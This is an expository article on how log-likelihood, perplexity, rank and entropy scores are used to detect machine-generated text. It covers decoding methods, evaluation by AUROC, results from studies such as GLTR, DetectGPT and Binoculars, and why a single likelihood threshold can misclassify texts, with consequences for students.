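# Log-Likelihood and Perturbation Baselines in the Detection of Machine-Generated Text

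## How a language model scores a text

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People mostly use such models to write, by having the program pick a continuation, add it to the text and repeat. Anyone who can run the model can also give it a finished passage and read off the probability it assigned to each word that came next. The oldest way to detect machine writing averages these probabilities and calls a passage machine-made when the average is high, because a program that writes by picking probable words should produce text made up of probable words. This reasoning holds only under certain conditions, so most later methods compare a passage's probability with a baseline, a value expected for a passage like it.

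People want detectors where it matters who wrote a text, as with invented news, fake product reviews and student essays. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee et al., 2023) cites earlier work in which human judges did only slightly better than chance at identifying machine-generated text. The pressure has since grown in universities. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports research by England's higher education regulator, which found that students can use AI tools to complete many assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. But a wrong flag can seriously harm a student. In 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York got a zero for an essay that Turnitin, a commercial detection service, scored as 100% AI-generated, though two other detectors classified it as human-written. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion,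 and Newsday reported that the family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the finding because of the university's reasoning and procedure, without deciding how accurate any of the detectors was. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports on a student in Houston who overturned an F on appeal.

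### From tokens to a score

Language models work on tokens, which correspond only roughly to words. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of common words, word fragments and punctuation marks. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "Hello world!", which becomes three tokens with the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: "Hello", " world" with its leading space, and "!". Rarer words become several tokens.

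At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the idea with the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Likely next words are "blue", "green" and "clear"; "refrigerator" is not one. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of a passage and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before position $i$. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole passage as a product:

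$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A product of several hundred small numbers is too tiny to handle conveniently, so in practice everyone takes logarithms and adds. The sum has a defect of its own, since each further token can only lower it and long texts come out improbable merely for being long. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect and gives the **average log-likelihood**:

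$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The average log-likelihood per token, $\ell(x)$, is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. **Perplexity**, $\mathrm{PPL}(x) = e^{-\ell(x)}$, expresses the same information on another scale, where lower values mean more predictable text. Some papers, including *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026), use $-\ell(x)$ and call it surprisal.

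Take the four-token sentence "Dogs bark loudly." with invented probabilities and ranks:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before | Natural logarithm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.02 | −3.91 | 9 |
| bark | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2 |
| loudly | 0.10 | −2.30 | 3 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001. Their logarithms add up to −9.21, so the average log-likelihood is −2.30 and the perplexity is exactly 10. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If "softly", with a probability of 0.001, replaces "loudly" and the other probabilities stay the same, the average log-likelihood falls to −3.45 and the perplexity rises to about 32. The score of a short text is unstable because one unexpected word can change it this much. The score also depends on the model, since another model would assign different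 probabilities to the same four tokens.

The last column of the table shows a token's **rank**, its place when the whole vocabulary stands in order of probability. The most probable token has rank 1. Writing $r_i$ for the rank of $x_i$, a detector can average the ranks or their logarithms:

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad \text{mean log-rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log r_i$$

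In the example, the mean rank is 3.75 and the mean log-rank is 1.00. Ranks run into the tens of thousands, and the logarithm limits the effect of the largest ones. A single odd name at rank 5,000 would dominate a paragraph's mean rank, but it adds only 8.5 to the sum of log-ranks.

**Entropy** differs from the other measures in that it ignores which token actually came at a given position. It is the average surprise to expect there, if the next token were a draw from the model's own distribution:

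$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of one half each, the entropy is 0.69; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. The entropy of a passage is the mean of $H_i$ over its positions. A passage can have low entropy and still a poor log-likelihood, if the model is confident at every step and the writer keeps doing something else.

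*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test collection for Chinese text, states the usual assumption about likelihood and rank, which is that machine text tends to follow the distribution its generator learned, and so may receive a higher likelihood, and that generation procedures favour tokens of high rank. The sources disagree about whether low or high entropy indicates machine text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) lists low entropy as the mark of a machine. Mitchell and colleagues started from the same hypothesis but found the opposite more often than not, so they counted high entropy as the sign of machine text.

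### How a model writes

To generate text, a program must choose one token from each list of probabilities. The most direct way is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called plain sampling, or sampling at temperature 1. The alternatives all shift probability towards the more likely tokens.

Temperature works on the logits, the raw numbers $u_v$ from which the model computes its probabilities. Sampling at temperature $t$ uses

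$$p_t(v) = \frac{e^{u_v/t}}{\sum_{w} e^{u_w/t}}$$

which amounts to raising every probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. Below 1, the likely tokens gain and the unlikely ones lose. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales. With $k = 1$ it becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the top token; with $k$ equal to the whole vocabulary it is plain sampling again, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes. Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$. Suppose that only four words could follow the Walden Pond opening, with the invented probabilities in the second column:

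| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 50% | 68.5% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| clear | 30% | 24.7% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| green | 15% | 6.2% | 0 | 15.8% |
| refrigerator | 5% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

Top-p sampling adapts the number of candidate words to each position, whereas top-k always keeps $k$ of them. A small $k$ excludes good words when hundreds would fit, and a large $k$ keeps bad words and raises their probability when only one or two would fit.

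The decoding method has a large effect on the quantity that a detector measures. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced nucleus (top-p) sampling, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents and computed the perplexity of the results under the same model. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy decoding gave 1.50, with nearly three quarters of its passages stuck in a repeating loop. Top-k with $k = 40$ gave 6.88, temperature 0.9 gave 10.25 and top-p at 0.95 gave 13.13. Plain sampling gave 22.73, so its text was much less predictable than the human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have substantial probability. Plain sampling occasionally picks one, and the model must then continue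 from a context that no longer makes much sense. In this experiment, a detector that looked for low perplexity would have caught the greedy text easily but ranked the plain samples as more likely to be human than the human text. Mitchell and colleagues, with other models and texts, also found that top-k and top-p sampling made detection easier on average than plain sampling did.

A text's score also depends on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Developers train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Base models complete text and do not follow instructions, as Minneker (2026) explains in a university lecture, so a base model that receives a request for a summary may add more sentences to the request. Developers make an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training a base model further on instructions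 with suitable answers, and commonly on human judgements of which answers are better. This training changes the next-token probabilities, so the base model and its tuned version will score the same passage differently.

An instruction-tuned model writes in reply to a prompt, which readers of the finished text normally don't see. If $c$ is the prompt, the model drew each token from $p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})$, but a detector without the prompt can compute only $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. Wang and colleagues call this a prompt conditioning gap. The problem is milder when a model simply continues a text, because the detector lacks only the opening.

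### The detection task

Detection means deciding whether a language model generated a passage. The **source model** is the model that generated a machine text, and the **scoring model** is the one whose probabilities the detector uses. In the experiments that take up most of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues use one model in both roles, testing whether a passage came from a particular model by scoring it with that model. They call this the white-box setting. The detector must be able to obtain a passage's log-probability, but it doesn't need access to the model's parameters or design, as the term "white-box" might suggest.

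Detectors often cannot get token probabilities from the model that may have written a text. In 2023 the public interface to ChatGPT did not score text, and *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) still lists missing token probabilities, especially for proprietary models, as a limit of likelihood methods. A detector must then use another model as a **surrogate**. In the strictest case, the black-box setting of Wang and colleagues, the detector has the passage but no information about which model might have produced it. Some interfaces give partial access. Those for two large commercial models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, did not return the complete distribution over the vocabulary, so Mitchell and colleagues could compute average log-likelihood for them but not rank, log-rank or entropy.

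Whatever access it has to the model, the detector reduces the passage to a single number, the score, and flags the passage if the score passes a threshold. Such methods are called **zero-shot** because nobody trains a classifier on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Trained classifiers can do very well on text like their training data, but they tend to overfit to its topics, and a new source model may require a new classifier. DetectGPT, which compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself, is zero-shot, and so is a bare likelihood threshold. The term is slightly loose because, although computing the score requires no examples, choosing the threshold requires seeing how known human and machine passages score.

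### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector uses average log-likelihood, and a test set has five machine texts and five human ones with these invented scores:

- Machine: −1.9, −2.1, −2.4, −2.6, −3.1
- Human: −2.5, −2.8, −3.0, −3.3, −3.6

With the threshold at −2.7, the detector flags four of the five machine texts and one of the five human texts. Its **recall**, the share of machine texts it flags, is 80%, and its **false-positive rate**, the share of human texts it flags, is 20%. A stricter threshold of −2.45 flags no human texts but lowers recall to 60%. A looser threshold of −3.2 flags all the machine texts but also three of the five human texts.

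To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. In the example, the machine text scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means that human texts tend to score higher. The entropy score of Mitchell and colleagues, which treats high entropy as the sign of a machine, had an average AUROC of 0.57 on both news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs but 0.38 on stories, where low entropy would have been the better sign.

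AUROC covers every threshold, including ones too lax for any university to defend, and it does not depend on how common machine text is. If 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-made, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 400 machine essays and 95 human ones, so nearly one in five flags is false. If only 100 of the essays are machine-made, the same detector flags 80 machine essays and 99 human ones.

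## The case for a simple likelihood threshold

Mitchell and colleagues describe a fixed threshold on average log-likelihood as the most common zero-shot method. The argument for it starts from how developers train and run language models and how people choose their words.

### Why machine text should score higher

A model writes by picking words to which it assigns high probability, but this alone is a weaker reason to use a likelihood threshold than it seems. If training succeeded completely, the model's distribution would match that of human writers, and plain sampling would produce text exactly as predictable as theirs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concede in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, that detection from content alone would be insufficient in that case.

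In practice, most systems don't sample plainly. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, observe that they draw from the head of the distribution, through methods such as top-k sampling or a low temperature, and that this bias seems necessary for fluent output. Its effect on likelihood is easy to calculate. If a program picks the next token from a distribution $q$ and the scoring model assigns the probabilities $p$, the expected log-probability at that position is

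$$\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Under plain sampling, $q$ equals $p$, and the sum is minus the entropy. Truncation moves probability from tokens with a low $p$ to tokens with a high $p$, so the sum rises. For the four invented continuations of the Walden Pond sentence, the sum is −1.14 with plain sampling, −1.04 with top-p at 0.9, −0.91 with temperature 0.5 and −0.88 with top-k at $k = 2$. A human writer whose choices matched the model's probabilities would also average −1.14.

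The difference of 0.26 between plain and top-k sampling is small compared with the variation between tokens, but averaging over a passage reduces that variation without changing the difference. If every position offered these same four choices, the average over 100 tokens would typically differ from its expected value by only about 0.06, and the averages for the two kinds of text would hardly overlap. Positions in real text vary far more than this, but the calculation still shows why a slight preference for likely words, which no reader would notice in a sentence, can become detectable over a page.

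Human text also scores lower because people choose words for their meaning. Someone looking at a green pond writes "green" even if the model gives "blue" more than three times the probability. Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that people use low-ranked words even where the model's probability is concentrated on a few words (low entropy), which sampling methods avoid. When they compared New York Times articles with GPT-2 text, the human articles contained more low-ranked words at both low and high entropy.

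### Early tests

The first detectors of this family looked for high perplexity rather than low. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2008), in *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, used it to flag web spam, the most advanced of which came from n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it, using counts from a collection of text. One spam page began "The necklace tree is being buttonholed to play cellos". Text like that is improbable under any reasonable model of English, so its perplexity is high.

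The experiment used articles from *Le Monde*, proceedings of the European Parliament and English Wikipedia, with each collection split into three parts to train the detector, train the generators and serve as natural text. Detectors were scored by F-measure, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. On texts of 2,000 words, a detector using a 3-gram model scored between 0.83 and 0.95 against 2-gram text, but only 0.20 to 0.39 against text from a 3-gram generator. A 4-gram detector did little better against the 3-gram generator, at 0.27 to 0.45. Generated text no longer looked improbable once the generator reproduced natural word patterns over the same short range that the detector examined.

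Lavergne and colleagues responded with a score that looks for missed connections between words. Let $h$ be the words before $w$, and $h'$ the same words without the first. The quantity

$$\mathrm{PKL}(h,w) = p(w \mid h)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid h)}{p(w \mid h')}$$

is large when $w$ is probable and the first word of $h$ does much to make it so. After "bed and", the word "breakfast" has a high value because "bed" calls for it, while "the" has a low one. The penalty for a word is the highest value that any word could have had in its place, minus the value of the word that came:

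$$S(h,w) = \max_v \mathrm{PKL}(h,v) - \mathrm{PKL}(h,w)$$

With 4-gram models, the average penalty raised the F-measure against the 3-gram generator to between 0.85 and 0.88. It did much worse than perplexity at detecting natural text stuffed with spam keywords, because the added words created contexts that were missing from the detector's training data. Training on Google's much larger n-gram collection largely fixed this problem. The first test in this line of work was a raw threshold, and the penalty introduced to improve on it already included a baseline taken from the model's own predictions.

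In 2019, Gehrmann and colleagues reported the opposite of the 2008 findings and attributed the change to better language models. Their tool, GLTR, colours each word of a passage by its rank under a language model: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. A story about unicorns written by GPT-2 had no purple words and very few red ones.

GLTR tested the idea on 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine-generated articles came from GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k at 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for local sports and election reports. The human-written ones came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. GLTR fitted a classifier on four of the sources and tested it on the other two, in every combination. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.71 using only the average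 probability of a word, and 0.87 using the share of words in each of four colours, which mark ranges of word rank. The AUROC varied by 0.25 across the combinations with average probability and by only 0.07 with the colours, so average probability worked well for some pairs of sources and badly for others. Words outside the model's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human text.

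GLTR also helped human readers. Thirty-five students had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the colours, then another 90 seconds to judge five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Solaiman and colleagues tested a simple threshold by scoring passages with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and setting a cut-off on total probability. For texts of equal length, total probability gives the same ranking as average log-likelihood. Half of the passages were human web text and half were GPT-2 text sampled with top-k at 40. The threshold classified 83 to 85% of them correctly, compared with 93 to 97%, depending on the size of the generator, for a simple trained classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. The threshold's accuracy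 fell to 76% when the generator had been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews but the detector still used the original model.

Within months, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) reported a less favourable result. The study compared three ways of sampling from GPT-2 Large, using excerpts of 192 tokens. The human text came from the same kind of web pages on which GPT-2 had trained, so that a detector could not rely on differences in genre. The table gives the accuracy of the threshold, of a BERT classifier trained on labelled examples, and of university students who had practised on ten texts. Guessing would give 50%.

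| Sampling method | Total-probability threshold | Trained BERT classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 61% | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 63% | 81% | 77% |
| Plain sampling | 65% | 79% | 71% |

The students did worst on top-k text and the trained classifier did best on it, which explains the paper's title. Top-k sampling removes the odd words that alert a reader, but it also narrows the vocabulary so much that the 500 most common tokens make up as much as 80% of the text. In human writing, it takes at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share.

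The likelihood threshold was an exception to this pattern, with slightly lower accuracy on truncated text than on plain samples. One reason may be that Ippolito and colleagues assigned each passage to the group with the closer mean likelihood. This rule can work whether machine text scores higher or lower than human text, so the 65% accuracy on plain samples doesn't show that machine text scored higher. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, plain samples from the same model were less predictable than human text.

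The 61% for top-k is harder to reconcile with the 83 to 85% that Solaiman and colleagues found at the same setting. Length probably matters, since they found short outputs harder to detect and tested their best trained classifier on 510 tokens. GLTR's four rank groups also did badly here, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56 compared with the original 0.87. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the difference to GLTR's human texts, which came from children's books, newspapers and journals and differ from GPT-2's training data in ways unrelated to authorship. That can hardly be the whole explanation for top-k, because the generating model did the scoring. No machine token should therefore have ranked below 40th, while a human excerpt of this length would almost always contain several that did.

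The threshold did better in later measurements by Mitchell and colleagues, even though they generated text by plain sampling. When the source model was also the scoring model, average log-likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.83 on news articles, 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 on stories. The AUROC was lower for larger generators. On Wikipedia paragraphs, it was 0.91 for GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.71 for GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. This decline would be expected if larger models come closer to the distribution of human text.

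### Tests on chatbot text

Most of the machine text people now encounter comes from instruction-tuned models, and the threshold has done well on it. In *ChatGPT or Human?*, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023) used GPT-2 to score short restaurant reviews. The human reviews had an average perplexity of 84, compared with 34 for those ChatGPT wrote on request. A threshold tuned on part of the data classified 84% of the remaining reviews correctly, although few were longer than a couple of sentences. When ChatGPT had rephrased human reviews, accuracy fell to 69%. *AI vs. Human* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version of GPTZero, a public detector, also relied mainly on perplexity. Ostrower, Dongare and Unnikrishnan (2025) found a related pattern while preparing an entry for a detection competition. Of the texts they examined, the human ones matched GPT-2's top prediction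 least often.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) provide the most extensive recent support in *Detecting the Machine*. They used two collections of answers to questions, one pairing human answers with ChatGPT's and the other pairing answers from Reddit with those of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Because chatbots tend to write longer answers, they matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. They then computed perplexities with five small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, which served as surrogates for the models that had written the answers. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 and averaged 0.91. The median perplexity of the machine answers was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of the human ones. Under the largest GPT-2 model, the medians were 6.4 for ChatGPT and 26.4 for people.

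The old method still works on these answers, because the machine text has lower perplexity, as GLTR and the GPT-2 threshold assumed. Baidya and colleagues call this a "polarity inversion", but it is inverted only for a detector that treats high perplexity as the sign of a machine, as Lavergne and colleagues did in 2008. That detector would have an AUROC of about 0.09 on these answers, and reversing its sign gives 0.91.

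The paper offers two explanations for the low perplexity: training pushes chatbots towards fluent, probable wording, and the scoring models share some training data with the chatbots. It doesn't test these explanations against each other. The evidence is also narrow, covering only English answers from two chatbots that are far weaker than current ones, and other studies have found cases where machine text has the higher perplexity.

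### What the method costs and what it assumes

A likelihood threshold takes little computation. A single run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every token in a passage, unless the passage is too long for the model to process at once. DetectGPT uses a second model to rewrite each passage, up to a hundred times in some of its experiments, and scores every rewrite, yet plain likelihood has outperformed it on some ChatGPT text. The scoring model can also be small. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did slightly better on ChatGPT's answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter version (0.91 against 0.89).

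A likelihood threshold also avoids the overfitting that affects trained classifiers. Baidya and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on 22 features of style such as sentence length and punctuation. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on the Mistral-7B collection, which it was trained on, but only 0.63 on the ChatGPT collection. Perplexity did about equally well on both. The best trained classifiers were stronger, however. RoBERTa, a larger neural model, reached 0.97 when trained on either collection and tested on the other.

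The method needs a threshold, and it assumes that one threshold fits all texts. High AUROCs within a collection are little evidence that one does. In nine of the ten tests by Baidya and colleagues, a passage's score was its rank among all the test passages, but a teacher with a single essay has nothing to rank it against and must use a fixed value. For the restaurant reviews, a perplexity of 50 would be a natural choice, since the averages were 34 for ChatGPT and 84 for people. In the ChatGPT collection of Baidya and colleagues, the median human answer had a perplexity of 44 under the smallest GPT-2, so the same threshold would have flagged more than half of the human answers.

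## Why the level of likelihood misleads

A single threshold on average log-likelihood can fail for three reasons. Some texts are more predictable than others, whoever wrote them. The averages for human and machine text may also be the same, in which case no threshold separates them well, even on one topic. Finally, averaging over a whole passage can hide differences that become clear when a detector considers each token's context.

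### Texts differ in predictability

A recipe is easier to predict than a poem, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The prompt behind a machine text also affects how predictable the text is, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. In their example, GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it described a Dr. Capy Cosmos, who studies black holes and peers through telescopes "with his large, round eyes". Under Falcon, an open language model, this passage had an average log-likelihood of −2.20, or a perplexity of about 9. That was well above the mean perplexity of both the human and the machine texts in their data, so a likelihood threshold would have classified the passage as human.

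GPT-4 wrote the passage from a prompt that called for words such as "capybara" and "telescopes", but Falcon scored those words without the prompt. DetectGPT also classified the passage as human, while Binoculars, a two-model score proposed by Hans and colleagues, classified it correctly. Human text can also be mistaken for machine text. The natural continuation of "1, 2, 3," is "4, 5, 6", which has very low perplexity whoever writes it, as do human texts that the scoring model has memorised.

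Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tested detection with and without the prompt. They asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to summarise news articles and compared its summaries with 200 human texts from the same news collection, scoring both with GPT-2 XL. Without the prompt, average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When they placed the prompt, including the article, before each machine summary and again averaged over only the summary's tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.998.

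That second figure exaggerates the value of the prompt, because Taguchi and colleagues supplied it when scoring the machine texts but not the human ones. Almost any passage becomes more predictable when it follows an article on the same subject. A fair test would score human and machine summaries of the same articles, using the same prompt for both. The 0.47 figure doesn't have this problem, and it shows that raw likelihood was useless for an ordinary task in which nobody was trying to evade detection.

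The more recent EchoPrompt detector, introduced in *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), avoids the unequal treatment by putting the same invented introduction before every passage. The introduction presents the passage as an AI assistant's reply to a user. Compared with an empty prompt, it raised AUROC by 13 to 15% with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model and by 5 to 6% with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came from the clause describing the passage as a response to a request. The introduction contains nothing about the passage's subject, so it cannot make the word "capybara" less surprising. It probably recovers only the part of the missing prompt that concerns the form of a reply.

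A simple calculation shows how much harm differences between topics can do. Suppose that the scores of human and machine texts on two topics follow bell curves with these invented averages, each with a standard deviation of 0.15:

| Topic | Machine average | Human average | AUROC within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.92 |
| B | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.92 |

On either topic, a random machine text scores 0.3 higher than a random human text on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of $0.15\sqrt{2} \approx 0.21$. The machine text therefore scores higher with probability $\Phi(0.3/0.21) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

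Now mix the topics in equal numbers. Half of all pairs consist of two texts on the same topic, and the machine text scores higher in 92% of them. In a quarter of the pairs, the machine text is on topic A and the human text on topic B, so the machine text nearly always scores higher. In the last quarter the topics are the other way round, and it nearly always scores lower. The pooled AUROC is

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 0.71$$

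A cut-off at −2.15, halfway between the two averages on topic A, flags 84% of the machine texts and 16% of the human ones on that topic, but practically nothing on topic B. A cut-off at −3.15 does equally well on topic B but flags practically every human text on topic A. A compromise at −2.65 separates the texts by topic instead of by origin, since it flags about 99% of all texts on topic A, human and machine alike, but only about 1% of the machine texts and almost none of the human ones on topic B.

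The result also depends on how topics are split between human and machine texts. If 80% of the machine texts are on topic B and 80% of the human texts are on topic A, the pooled AUROC falls to 0.34, although machine texts still score higher within each topic. If the proportions are reversed, it rises to 0.93, slightly above the AUROC on either topic alone. A test collection whose human and machine texts cover different subjects can therefore make the same detector look useless or excellent.

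Subtracting −2.15 from every score on topic A and −3.15 from every score on topic B would restore the full 0.92, which is the argument for using a baseline. For a real essay, the right number to subtract is hard to find when nobody knows the prompt and there are no similar texts to compare it with.

### When the two averages coincide

A baseline for the topic doesn't help if human and machine texts on that topic have the same average. Whether they do depends on two properties of the model. Let $p$ be the source model, which also does the scoring, and let $h$ be the distribution of human text. For text sampled from $p$ at temperature 1, the expected average log-likelihood is

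$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right] = -H$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy per token over its own generations. This extends to a whole passage the earlier result for a single position. For human text, the same average has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim h}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right] = -L$$

where $L$ is the model's log loss, the quantity that training reduces. Machine text therefore exceeds human text by $L - H$ on average. A likelihood threshold works as intended only if the model's entropy is lower than its log loss. If the two are equal, the gap vanishes, and if the entropy is higher, human text has the higher average.

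The gap can vanish even when the model imitates human writing poorly. Suppose people choose between two words and pick the more common one 90% of the time. The table compares four models that give the more common word different probabilities.

| Model's probability for the commoner word | Machine average, $-H$ | Human average, $-L$ | Gap, $L-H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
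| 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.20 | −0.35 | +0.15 |

The model at 95% is overconfident: it uses the commoner word more often than people do, and its text scores higher than theirs. The model at 80% is underconfident and uses the rarer word twice as often as people do, so its text scores lower. The model at 90% matches people exactly. The model at 50% is badly wrong, and anyone who counted its words would notice, but it gives every text the same probability and likelihood cannot reveal the error. (Equal averages don't force an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since one kind of text may vary more than the other, but they remove the difference that a threshold is meant to exploit.)

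Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared the two quantities in four models of the time and found the entropy higher in all of them. They reported both as exponentials, on the same scale as perplexity. The first numeric column gives the model's perplexity on human text, the second gives the corresponding figure for its own generations, and the last gives the gap $L-H$ that these figures imply.

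| Model and training text | Human text | Model's own text | Gap, $L-H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | −0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM, Billion Word corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 | −0.51 |
| Transformer, Billion Word corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 | −0.21 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | −0.95 |

LSTMs are an older type of neural network than the transformer, which GPT-2 and its successors use. For GPT-2, a gap of −0.95 means that the geometric mean probability of tokens was less than 40% as high in its own text as in human text.

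The entropy rises as a generation gets longer, because the odd choices that Holtzman and colleagues found in plain samples compound. In training, a model always has correct human words before it, but when it generates, each odd choice makes its next predictions vaguer and further odd choices more likely. Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap. If a slightly smoothed version of the model has a log loss within about $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, then for texts of $T$ words and a vocabulary of $M$ words,

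$$|L-H| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The limit is very loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, it allows a gap of about 15, but the maximum entropy for that vocabulary is 10.8. Even if a model predicts human text almost perfectly, one word at a time, there is therefore no guarantee about how predictable its own text will be.

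Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the problem persists in the far larger and better models developed since 2019. They call a model entropy-calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss. They studied base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories written in answer to Reddit prompts, and solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with any prompt or problem, and generated up to 1,024 more. Using 5,000 examples in each setting, they compared the entropy at every step with the log loss on the human original.

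The log loss stayed level or fell slightly as the human texts went on, while the entropy of the generations climbed above it and kept rising. On articles and stories, the entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues report a scaling exponent of about −0.05 for these two kinds of prose, which means that a model ten times as large has a gap between entropy and log loss only about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was around −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. The two newest model families improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 on prose.

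Cao and colleagues base their explanation on rare words. They consider a model that goes astray whenever it generates a word it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating a word seen only once after $m$ words of training falls roughly as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. In code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. In prose, it was close to 1, which gives an exponent close to zero, because more training data keeps bringing in new words that occur once. The predictions roughly match the measured exponents, but there were only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues ask for tests on more.

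Instruction tuning had the opposite effect from long generation. It lowered entropy and raised log loss, and both changes increase $L-H$. In the largest tuned models, entropy was below log loss, so their text should score higher than human text under the model that wrote it. Reducing the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 also lowered entropy and raised log loss. The effect of tuning appeared to grow with model size in some families, but not reliably in all.

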